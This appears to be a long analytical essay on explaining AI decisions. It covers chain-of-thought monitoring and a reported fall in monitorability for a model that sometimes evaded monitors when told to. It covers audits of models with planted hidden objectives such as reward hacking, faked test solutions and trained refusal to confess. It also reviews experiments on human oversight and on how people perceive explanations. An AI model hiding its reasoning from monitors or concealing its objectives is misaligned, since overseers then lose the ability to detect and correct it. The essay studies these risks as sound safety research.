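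Their main argument is based on how language models work. Nearly all of the most capable models are Transformers, which process each word through a fixed stack of layers, from first to last. Information can return from a later layer to an earlier one only if the model writes a word and then processes that word starting from the first layer. A problem that needs enough consecutive steps therefore forces the model to write down intermediate results, much as most people need paper for long division. If the most dangerous actions need long planning, the model has to write down some of the plan. People can usually understand that text because models learn to write from human language, though this is not guaranteed.

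On easier tasks a model may write out its reasoning only from habit. Experiments with hints mostly test this habit, since a model needs little reasoning to copy an answer. A low score on them counts against using the chain of thought to tell a claimant why an agency refused her. It counts less against using the chain of thought to detect a complicated cyberattack, which the model might be unable to plan without writing. Korbak and colleagues accept that when a task needs no written reasoning, an innocent-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence of safety. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concludes that a safety case based on such monitoring would also have to establish what dangerous things a model can do without writing out its reasoning.

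Korbak and colleagues warn that developers could easily lose monitorability. More reinforcement learning might make the written reasoning drift from ordinary language, and new designs might let models reason at length without writing. They want developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them before training or releasing a model.

They make no recommendation on whether users should see the reasoning. If users could see it, they might report problems, but the company would be under pressure to train the reasoning to look respectable, which could make it less informative to monitors. This is a better argument for confidential access than most of the reasons companies give. A company can give an outside assessor access without making the reasoning public. METR (2026) received the raw chain of thought of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for its evaluation, but it worked under a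 non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

### The fall in monitorability at OpenAI

Researchers measure monitorability with an extension of the hint experiment. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses this score:

score = min( P(Z = 1 | X = 1, Y = 1) / R, 1 )

X = 1 means that the testers made an intervention, such as adding a hint, Y = 1 that the model passed the task, and Z = 1 that the monitor identified the intervention as the reason. R is the minimum share of the passes that the intervention caused. Suppose a model passes 40 runs in 100 without a hint and 80 in 100 with one. The hint must have caused at least 40 of the 80 passes, so R is 0.5. If the monitor flags 30 of the 80, its detection rate is 0.375 and its score is 0.375/0.5, or 0.75. A monitor that flagged every run would score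 1, so testers need to count false alarms separately.

Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published a broad set of monitorability tests in 2025. They found that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor, according to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026). OpenAI has also tested whether models can make their reasoning follow rules on request, since a model that cannot do this would probably struggle to disguise its reasoning. The Decoder reported in March 2026 that GPT-5.4 Thinking managed this in only 0.3 per cent of chains of thought 10,000 characters long. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi judged the next model's results mostly similar to earlier ones.

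OpenAI's *Safety overview* of 3 September 2026 reported lower monitorability for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better able to control its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. The system card, the technical report that accompanies a release, called the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

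OpenAI adds that these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to hide, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety rules. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is encouraging, but it needs to be read together with the test results, because a monitor that misses more misbehaviour also raises fewer flags. To take invented figures, if a monitor caught 80 per cent of one model's misbehaviour and 40 per cent of another's, the second would get half as many flags even if both misbehaved equally often. This problem arises only insofar as the flags depend on the model's reasoning. On 9 September OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings and should be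 considered alongside the limits of monitoring.

The cause of the fall is unclear. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which send information through the same layers several times and so can do more computation before writing each word. If Korbak and colleagues are right, this should reduce how much a model has to write down. Several of the alarmed experts feared that competitors would copy the design and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. They did not claim that the design had necessarily made Astra harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry standard on monitorability. Without one, developers that keep their models' reasoning readable may fall behind those that don't.

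### Auditing models with planted flaws

OpenAI concluded from Astra that developers need ways of auditing a model that go beyond its chain of thought. Interpretability research offers one, since it examines a model's internal activity instead of what the model writes. To test auditing methods, researchers can plant a flaw in a model and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. Marks and colleagues did this in 2025 with four teams that had different access to the model. The planted flaw was a hidden objective of reward hacking, or earning a high score by exploiting weaknesses in how the model is graded. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. Auditors can therefore sometimes uncover a hidden objective, but four teams are too few to separate the effect of better access from that of the teams' skill.

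Bricken and colleagues made the experiment repeatable in 2025 by replacing the human auditors with AI agents. Sheshadri and colleagues then used such an agent on a much more varied set of models. They planted 14 behaviours in a language model, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and a habit of giving Anthropic researchers only praise. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it, which produced 56 models. The agent could chat with each model and usually had one other tool. It then made ten guesses at the planted behaviour, and the researchers counted a success if any of them was right.

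The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with chat alone. The best additional tool, which used another model to generate many varied prompts, raised this to 58 per cent without any access to the model's internal workings. Interpretability tools did less well. On the models easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with them than without. On the most difficult group, no tool added more than 2.1 percentage points.

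Individual cases suggest what went wrong. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can label. One model had a planted scepticism about AI regulation, and the autoencoder found features about regulation and criticism of government. The agent then asked about AI policy and found the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone. Two of the prompting tools did better, with 15 of 16. Another model faked solutions to programming problems by hardcoding the test cases. The autoencoder found features about competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the flaw.

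There are reasons to expect more from interpretability. A model may not be able to control its internal activity the way it controls what it writes, so an internal check might catch what a monitor misses. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which access to outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. And the agent in AuditBench used several tools poorly, so an audit with better tools or a more capable auditor might do better.

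The case against relying on interpretability now seems stronger. Korbak and colleagues, who would welcome interpretable models, wrote in 2025 that reliable tools for overseeing AI agents would require further research breakthroughs, and AuditBench does not look like such a breakthrough. Internal features can also mislead, as saliency maps did. One tool that altered internal activity to make models more honest often led them to confess to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating. An assessor can use interpretability to decide where to look, and then test her suspicion on the model's behaviour. If the safety argument required her to understand how the most capable models work inside, probably no developer could meet that requirement today.

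Researchers can make these comparisons because they planted the flaws and know the right answer, but planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Narrow training like AuditBench's changes a small and fairly readable part of the model, whereas a flaw that develops during ordinary training may be spread more widely. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge both this and that nobody knows which of their training methods produces models most like those developers will need to audit.

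Every model in AuditBench also had a planted flaw, so the experiment measures how often an auditor finds a flaw that exists, but not how often she would report a flaw in a sound model or how much a clean result should reassure her. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its model has a serious hidden flaw, and that a sound model always passes the audit. If the audit finds 58 per cent of flaws, a clean result lowers the chance to about 9.5 per cent. If it finds 22 per cent, the average for the most difficult group in AuditBench, the chance is still about 16 per cent. If natural flaws are harder to find than planted ones, the chance of a flaw after a clean result is higher still, and experiments with planted flaws cannot show by how much.

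## Experiments with people who oversee AI systems

An explanation gives the official who signs the refusal letter control over the decision only if she uses it to notice mistakes, even when the explanation accurately reflects the model. Researchers have tested whether people use explanations this way. In a typical experiment, they include some wrong outputs, then show one group only the system's outputs and another group also how or why the system reached them. If the control argument is right, the second group should catch more of the errors.

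### What it takes to be in control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where critics feared that nobody would be responsible for the harm a machine did. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, 2018) sets two necessary conditions for it. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The tracing condition requires that what the system does can always be traced to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. That person must be in a position to understand what the system can do and to see that others may hold them responsible for what it does.

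Benefits software that counts a sister's wages as the claimant's own fails the tracking condition, because a legally relevant fact doesn't affect its output. The tracing condition requires someone to understand the system, but that person could be an engineer who never sees the claimant's file. The control argument is stricter, because it requires the official handling the case to be able to recognise a wrong output.

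The European Union's AI Act also puts demands on the person using the system. Article 13 will require developers of high-risk systems, which include software that assesses eligibility for public benefits, to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret and properly use the output. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Where appropriate, they must also say how well it works for particular groups and help users interpret its output. Under Article 14, developers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its capacities and limits, spot malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to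 trust a machine's output too much.

Both articles assume that a person who understands a system better will supervise it better, though neither requires an overseer to follow the calculation behind every output. Researchers test this assumption by measuring overreliance, the share of a system's wrong outputs that people accept.

### The apartment with three bathrooms

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 3,800 laypeople in four experiments to estimate the prices of New York apartments using a simple statistical model. Some participants saw the model's formula, which in its shortest version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Others saw the same predictions without the formula. Most of the apartments were ordinary, but one had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, so the model greatly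 overestimated its price.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw the short formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, so they evidently understood it. But they followed the model's advice no more closely on ordinary apartments, where following it would have helped them. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw a formula corrected the model less than people who saw none. The gap was about 0.2 standard deviations, calculated from the published test statistics. In a second experiment, with 750 participants and lower prices, the gap was about a third of a standard deviation.

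In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and the gap disappeared. The researchers suspected that the formula had distracted people from the apartment, so they tested another 800 people and warned half of them that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the formula again did worse than those who didn't, but only when there was no warning. With the warning, both groups corrected the model more and did about equally well. Overload is therefore a plausible explanation, though people may also have stayed close to the first number they had in mind.

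These results count against the control argument's third premise, that people must understand a system to spot its errors. People who couldn't see how the model worked corrected its worst mistake more than people who could. Those who couldn't see it still knew enough about apartments to doubt the price.

The visible formula did help the researchers themselves. They invented the apartment with three bathrooms because they could see from the formula that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. Caruana's team found the asthma rule in much the same way. A readable model may therefore be more useful to people who have the time and a reason to look for its faults than to someone paid 2.50 dollars to price two dozen apartments.

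### When an explanation argues for the wrong answer

Overload is a less convincing explanation when there is little information to read. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law-school admission test. The AI systems were language classifiers trained to choose between fixed answers. In many earlier experiments, the AI had been much more accurate than the participants, so an explanation could raise their scores simply by persuading them to agree with the AI. Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which people and AI were about equally accurate.

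One group saw the AI's recommendation and how confident it was. Other groups also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words behind the recommendation or gave a short argument for it. About 100 people completed each version of each task. On beer reviews, people were right 82 per cent of the time alone and 89 per cent with the recommendation and confidence. When they also saw highlights for the recommended answer, they were right 88 per cent of the time. Explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either, even when a human expert had written them.

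The averages combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, an explanation of the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, the same kind of explanation improved accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Most people could see the AI's mistakes on book reviews for themselves, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that they therefore learned to rely on it less.

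Some psychologists think that merely having an explanation makes people trust a recommendation, but the explanation's content may also persuade them. For example, a review can begin with praise and end with a complaint. If the AI wrongly calls the review positive and highlights the praise, the reader sees real evidence for the wrong answer and may stop before reaching the complaint. Researchers also tested highlighting evidence for both answers. This made people less likely to accept the AI's mistakes on beer reviews, but also less accurate when the AI was right.

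The benefits official could be misled in the same way. If the software's stated reason for refusing the claim is a missing document, she may confirm that the document is missing and approve the refusal without ever looking at the wages.

### The cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues suspected that many explanations fail because checking them takes about as much effort as doing the task. In five studies, they asked 731 online participants to find the right exit from a maze with the help of a simulated AI. The AI was right 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, its proposed route went through a wall.

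In the first study, 340 people saw either the suggested exit alone or the exit with the route highlighted. The highlighting made no clear difference in small and medium-sized mazes, but it reduced overreliance in the largest, a 50-by-50 grid. The estimated difference was 1.74 on the statistical model's scale (95 per cent credible interval 0.89 to 2.76). A large maze takes a long time to solve, but anyone can follow a highlighted route and see whether it crosses a wall.

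Another 170 people saw the same routes written out as directions, such as "left, up, right". They accepted more wrong answers than people who saw highlighted routes, and about as many as those who got no explanation. This is some evidence against the idea that any explanation increases trust. In a small exploratory study, the part of a route beyond an illegal crossing turned blue, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer. In a study of 114 people, overreliance was lower when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

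The maze experiment shows that people without training can catch errors when the explanation makes them easy to find, but few explanations of real decisions make an error as obvious as a line through a wall does. A list of the factors that weighed most heavily in a refusal does not reveal whether any of them was wrong. A statement that the agency had counted wages from a particular employer, with the name on the payslip shown beside the claimant's name, would come much closer. The official could check it in seconds without knowing anything about the model.

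Agencies could also try to make officials think harder. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that did this, for example by making people wait for the explanation. People accepted fewer wrong recommendations, but also fewer right ones. They performed best under the arrangements they liked and trusted least, which suggests that an agency should not choose an interface by asking which one its staff prefer.

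### Clinicians with a biased model

Online workers may know or care too little about the task. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested professionals instead. Doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states took part between April 2022 and January 2023, according to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital clinicians. They read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions without them. The explanations marked the parts of an image that had influenced the model.

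The clinicians' accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher with an ordinary model and its explanations than without AI. When the model was systematically biased, accuracy fell by 11.3 points, and Jabbour and colleagues found that explanations did not mitigate the harm. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations showed the model using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But the clinicians had to work out what a highlighted patch of bone implied about the model, which is much harder than seeing a line cross a wall.

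This is stronger evidence about oversight than the mazes provide, because the participants knew enough to make the diagnoses and the errors resembled ones that real models make. However, the participants worked from written cases, and their mistakes could not harm patients.

Other medical results are less damaging to explanations but hardly support the control argument. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent alone, 87.7 per cent with AI predictions and 88.5 per cent with predictions and explanations, and the last increase was not statistically significant. The surgeons worked under the three conditions in that order, so any benefit from practice should have favoured the explanations.

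*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but every piece of advice in the experiment was correct, so people who agreed with the system more often were bound to score better. The result gives doctors a reason to favor explanations when the system is right, but the experiment did not test whether they would notice its mistakes.

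### Whether people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average score of one group − average score of the other) / standard deviation,

with a correction for small samples. This puts tests with different scoring systems on one scale. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. Explanations made no significant difference to either comparison.

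Where people on their own were better at the task than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but it fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in four experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues or Bansal and colleagues report.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 |
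| Predicting a person's income category | 65 | 75 | 73 |
| Judging beer reviews, with the AI's confidence shown | 82 | 84 | 89 |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81 | 73 | 90 |

A little arithmetic suggests why an accurate system is hard to improve by supervision. Suppose a share e of its outputs is wrong. The official corrects a share c of the wrong outputs, but she also overrides a share f of the right ones by mistake. The error rate after her review is

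e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f,

so the review reduces errors only if ec is greater than (1 − e)f. If 20 per cent of outputs are wrong and she catches half of them, she can mistakenly override up to 12.5 per cent of the right outputs before her review does more harm than good. If only 2 per cent are wrong, the limit is about 1 per cent. Explanations that make people agree with the system in general reduce both c and f, which could explain why Bansal and colleagues found almost no overall effect.

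These comparisons measure accuracy, and an official might have good reasons to stay in charge even if the software alone would make fewer mistakes. If the law forbids the agency to fully automate the decision, the relevant comparison is between the official with the software and the official without it. On average, people did better with the software.

The 2024 analysis mostly covered older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated it for generative AI, which includes language models, and found a similar pattern in 1,955 results from 420 papers available by October 2026. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results from experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 when outlying experiments were excluded.

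This time explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. This doesn't show that people noticed more of the system's errors, because the gain could come from agreeing more often with a system that is usually right. Vaccaro and colleagues also describe the finding as exploratory, because experiments with explanations may differ from others in further ways and the analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only samples of 30 papers at each stage.

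Gains were also larger when people and AI divided the work between them. This fits a suggestion from the 2024 analysis that designers should give the AI only the parts of a task it does clearly better than people. An agency might let software add up a claimant's income but have an official decide whose income counts. The official would then have to form her own judgement, as participants in the third apartment experiment did.

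Neither analysis measures how often a supervisor stops an AI agent before it does something harmful. The maze experiments give some reason for concern. An agent may take hundreds of steps on its own, and if reading its log takes nearly as long as doing the job, many supervisors will probably approve the work without reading the log. Publishing more of the log would make this worse unless supervisors were also directed to the steps that mattered.

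### What short online tasks leave out

Bansal's participants spent about 13 minutes on the reviews, around 17 seconds on each, and learned immediately whether they were right. The AI was wrong on 8 of the 50 reviews. An official who handles 30 files a day with software that is wrong on 2 per cent of them would get a wrong output roughly every other day, and might never find out which one. Because staying alert for rare errors over months is a different task from catching frequent ones in a quarter of an hour, the experiments could make officials look better at oversight than they are.

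These experiments could also make officials look worse at overseeing AI than they are. An official knows the statute, can telephone the claimant, may learn over several months where the software tends to go wrong, and has more at stake than the few cents a participant can earn. In the 2026 analysis, online workers gained less from AI than other participants did, so experiments that rely on them may understate what professionals can do with it. Bansal and colleagues also removed reviews whose correct label was unclear, whereas officials can't set aside difficult claims.

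Experiments on individuals also leave out the pressures of working in an organisation. Someone who overrides the software and is wrong may have to defend herself to her manager, whereas she could have blamed the software if she had followed it. Staff cuts like those Citron reported in Florida leave less time for each file. Either pressure could cancel the benefit of an explanation that worked well in a laboratory.

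These experiments also score people on one case at a time, although some faults are visible only across many cases. A supervisor who read a hundred explanations might notice that the agency kept counting relatives' wages, while officials who had each seen only one such refusal might think it reasonable. None of the experiments above was designed to test whether supervisors find such patterns more often when they have explanations.

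### Laws that rely on a human reviewer

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and manuals that call for people to oversee the algorithms governments use. Canada, for instance, requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system. Washington State allows agencies to use facial recognition in high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review". Green found that these policies seldom cite evidence that such oversight works, and that most of the research suggests people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them.

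More troublingly, he claims that the rules can do harm. If human review is required, a legislature may accept an algorithm it would otherwise have rejected as inaccurate or unfair. If the algorithm then causes harm, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the official who approved the output. The public gets a false sense of security, and a junior official becomes responsible for a system she did not choose and may be unable to correct.

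One objection is that oversight fails when organisations do it badly. An official with ten minutes for each file, training in the system's known faults and the authority to overrule it may do far better than an online worker. Article 26 of the AI Act partly addresses this by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Experiments also support the objection, since higher pay, warnings about unusual cases and explanations that were easy to check all made people rely less on wrong outputs. The child-welfare staff in Allegheny County who distrusted their model are an example from real work.

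But general professional training is evidently not enough, because the clinicians in Jabbour's study knew their field and were free to ignore the model. They may have lacked specific knowledge of the model's faults. An agency can train its staff to look for those faults only after someone has discovered them, and a developer that examines its model closely is better placed to do that than an official with a queue of claimants. Article 13's requirement to disclose a system's known limits could therefore do more for oversight than an explanation of every output.

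Before an agency uses an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, Green wants the agency to justify in writing why the algorithm is suitable and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification. Green does not propose abolishing human review, but his proposal moves much of the control from the official overseeing the algorithm to the people who decide whether the agency should have it at all. This also fits Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven's tracing condition, which allows the responsible person to be someone other than the operator.

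Public approval could add to the procedural burden that Caputo describes, but the demand for evidence seems reasonable whatever one thinks of public approval. An agency could add files with known errors to its officials' usual work, give only some of the officials explanations, and count how many errors each group caught before any letters went out. It would learn more about its own oversight from a few months of this than from maze experiments.

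## Experiments and surveys with people subject to decisions

When an agency refuses a woman's claim, an explanation might persuade her that the agency treated her fairly. It might also show her that the agency counted her sister's wages and that she should therefore appeal. An explanation can do either without the other, but most experiments have measured only whether it persuades. Researchers describe a decision to people, vary what they disclose about it, and ask them how fair it was or how much they trust it.

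### Losing a case in court

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some read how the AI worked (a process explanation), some read how it had reached its recommendation (an outcome explanation), and the rest read no explanation. UCD Smurfit School's press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, gives the results on seven-point scales. Cognitive trust, or confidence that the process was reliable, was 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Affective trust, which is more a matter of feeling, rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 with a process explanation and to 4.33 with an outcome explanation.

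These differences are sizeable, but smaller than they sound in the headline. If the scales run from 1 to 7, with a midpoint of 4, people who read an explanation were roughly neutral about the process and still leaned towards appealing.

It is more worrying that the two explanations had similar effects. A general account of how an AI system works lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, nearly as much as the 0.93 points for an account of how the AI had reached its recommendation. But the general account contains nothing about the loser's own case, so it can't show her that the court made a mistake in it.

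The researchers think that explanations build trust by making the procedure seem fair, and above all by making people feel respected. Respect accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the relationship between explanation and trust, which fits Tyler's theory of why people accept decisions that go against them. The figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers varied the explanation and not the respect, and people who are generally well disposed towards courts may report both more respect and more trust. If the theory is right, it should also concern courts, because explaining a wrong ruling could make people feel respected and so lead them to trust it.

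### Which explanations seem fair

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues compared four styles of explanation in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018). In one of their invented cases, an insurer's software refuses the cheapest premium to Sarah, a 35-year-old driver. An input-influence explanation shows how strongly each factor, such as driving at night, counted for or against her. A sensitivity explanation, a kind of counterfactual, is that she would have qualified if no more than 10 per cent of her driving had been at night. A demographic explanation gives the share of drivers in her age group who qualified. A case-based explanation describes Claire, an earlier customer with a similar record, who had an accident the following year.

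In an online experiment, 325 people each read a dozen such cases, with either one style of explanation throughout or none. The style made little difference to how fair they thought the decisions were. When another 65 people saw all four styles applied to the same person, they rated decisions with case-based explanations as less fair than those with sensitivity explanations. Binns and colleagues suggest that people who keep seeing one style get used to it and attend to the facts of each case instead. Their tests compared the styles with one another but not with the no-explanation group, so the first result does not show that explaining is useless.

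Nineteen people also talked through the cases in a laboratory, and their remarks help explain why people disliked case-based explanations. One objected that Joel's poor performance was no reason to expect the same of Jing. This resembles the complaint about fining a driver because people with sports cars often speed. If a model's decisions do depend on people's resemblance to earlier customers, the least popular style of explanation may be the most accurate. A company that chose explanations to make its decisions seem fair would drop that style, and its customers would lose the information that gave them a reason to object. Binns and colleagues warn that an explanation might inflate people's sense of justice by playing on cognitive biases.

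People can also rate a decision more highly and still object to it. *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021) reports a pilot experiment in which average ratings ranged, depending on the explanation, from 2.79 to 3.92 for how well the system informed people and from 3.28 to 3.91 for the procedure. Many participants approved of automation because it applied the same rules to everyone. Many also objected to the system considering education or a property's location, which they could do only because the researchers had disclosed the factors.

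Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 58 people what they would want to know after a bank refused a home loan. The most popular explanation combined the influence of each factor with a counterfactual. It got 43 per cent of the votes for best explanation overall, but its lead was smaller, with 29 per cent, when people chose the explanations that would best help someone contest the refusal. When the researchers asked what they would contest, 28 of the 58 named the factors or their weights, and 10 named the use of AI itself.

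### Access, explanation and a chance to contest

An agency can publish its algorithm, explain its individual decisions, or do both. Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, tested the effects of publication and explanation separately. One scenario described a refused visa, where the official has little discretion, and another a suspicion of welfare fraud, where the official has more. Explanation made the decision-making seem more trustworthy, but access to the algorithm did not have a comparable effect. According to FORRT's atlas of replications, Fang and colleagues repeated the study in 2025 with mixed results. Explanation again increased trust, but this time access also had an effect.

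The original result is easy to understand, since most people can do nothing with an algorithm they cannot read. Agencies still have reason to disclose their algorithms, because journalists and auditors can use that access to find faults, whether or not it makes the public more trusting.

The main experiment by Yurrita and colleagues separately varied explanation, human oversight and the right to contest. Its 267 participants read about Kim, a fictional applicant whom a bank had refused a loan for a house or a holiday. All of them saw what information Kim had given the bank. Some also learned how much each item had counted and what would have changed the result. In some versions, a bank employee checked the decision whenever the system's confidence was low. Depending on the version, Kim had no way to contest the decision, could object and send new information to the same system, or could ask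 a person who had not been involved to make a new decision.

Explanation improved people's ratings of how well the bank had informed Kim, and the right to contest improved their ratings of the procedure. People who gave higher ratings on either measure also tended to rate overall fairness higher. Yurrita and colleagues found no evidence that human oversight or how high the stakes were made a difference. They chose a sample size to detect medium-sized effects, so the experiment could easily have missed a small one.

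This result partly supports the procedural-justice argument, because people evidently value a chance to contest decisions and don't see an explanation as a substitute. But even participants who read that Kim could appeal sometimes rated Kim's chance to be heard and to influence the outcome as low. They may well have been right, since a second review by the same system offers little real hearing. Yurrita and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which none of several appeal designs made decisions seem fairer.

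The evidence on human involvement is mixed. The 2023 experiment suggested that adding a person could make the process seem less consistent and more open to bias. In a later experiment with 223 people, Yurrita, Verma and their co-authors found that the decision-maker's profile affected how able, well-meaning and honest the decision-maker seemed, and that perceived ability and honesty in turn affected how fair the decision seemed. An agency that wants to reassure claimants may therefore do better to name a competent reviewer than to promise "human oversight". However, the experiments with overseers give little assurance that the reviewer will catch mistakes.

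For *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, Yurrita Semperena (2025) interviewed people about a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals. She found that their capacity to contest a decision depends on others, including front-line officials and outside parties who help them make sense of it. This suggests that the usual picture of an appeal, with one claimant writing to one agency, is too narrow. Vredenburgh's claimants in Indiana lost this kind of help when they lost the caseworker they used to ring.

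### When fewer people appeal

Whether the fall in appeals in the Dublin result is good news depends on who stops appealing, though a court might welcome it because appeals are expensive and many fail. Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly, and whoever hears an appeal always gets it right. With no explanation, 30 per cent of both the wrongly and the rightly refused appeal. One kind of explanation reassures everybody equally, so only 20 per cent of each group appeal. Another shows people the facts the agency used, so 60 per cent of the wrongly refused appeal, but only 10 per cent of the rightly refused do.

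| | No explanation | Explanation that reassures | Explanation that people can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals against wrong refusals | 30 | 20 | 60 |
| Appeals against right refusals | 270 | 180 | 90 |
| All appeals | 300 | 200 | 150 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Wrong refusals that stand | 70 | 80 | 40 |

The numbers are invented, but they show why a fall in appeals can be a good or a bad sign. Both explanations reduce appeals, and the better one reduces them more. The reassuring explanation leaves ten more people without money they are entitled to, but an agency that looked only at the number of appeals, or at a survey of trust, would count it as a success.

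The share of appeals that succeed is more informative. It stays at 10 per cent if an explanation only calms people, and rises if the explanation helps them tell a wrong refusal from a right one. The measure isn't perfect, because hearing officers who defer to the computer will reject good appeals as well as bad ones, but most agencies could calculate it from records they already have.

The Dublin study measured how much people wanted to appeal without separating justified appeals from unjustified ones, so its results do not show whether the explanations helped people judge when to appeal or only reassured them. The small difference between its process and outcome explanations suggests reassurance, since the process explanation would not have helped people tell which rulings warranted an appeal. *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision-Making*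 (2023) argues that researchers should study the effect of explanations on perceived fairness together with people's ability to contest. Yurrita's experiment partly did this by varying both the explanations and the ability to contest, but it measured what people thought of Kim's right to contest, not whether Kim could have used it to win.

### Whether the content matters

If explanations work mainly by reassuring people, an empty explanation might work about as well as a good one. The closest evidence comes from *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025), which studied police algorithms that make recommendations to the public. The second of its two experiments, with 1,005 people, tested explanations that gave specific instructions for getting the service a person wanted. The researchers concluded that explanation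 in any form strengthened trust, including behaviour that depends on trust. They suggest that people may respond to the government's effort to explain, whatever kind of explanation it gives.

This is not quite a test of empty explanations, because instructions for getting a service are useful. Other results suggest that people notice when an explanation contains nothing they can use. One participant in Binns's laboratory study, who read that 1.5 per cent of women had had their accounts frozen, complained that the explanation "gives you nothing". Ratings in the 2021 pilot also varied with the explanation people saw.

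People find it much harder to notice that an explanation is false. Binns and colleagues acknowledged that they did not study how faithfully an explanation conveys a model's logic. They wrote their explanations themselves instead of taking them from real models, and their participants could not have known the difference. A bank could probably earn the same goodwill by telling Sarah that her night driving had counted against her when the real reason was her postcode.

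In experiments with people who make decisions using AI, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl (2023) also found that explanations influenced how fair people thought a system was, but did not help them tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* reports that these perceptions of fairness were related to how closely people followed the recommendations. Someone subject to a decision might be better able to tell whether it is correct, but only if the explanation mentions facts that she can check.

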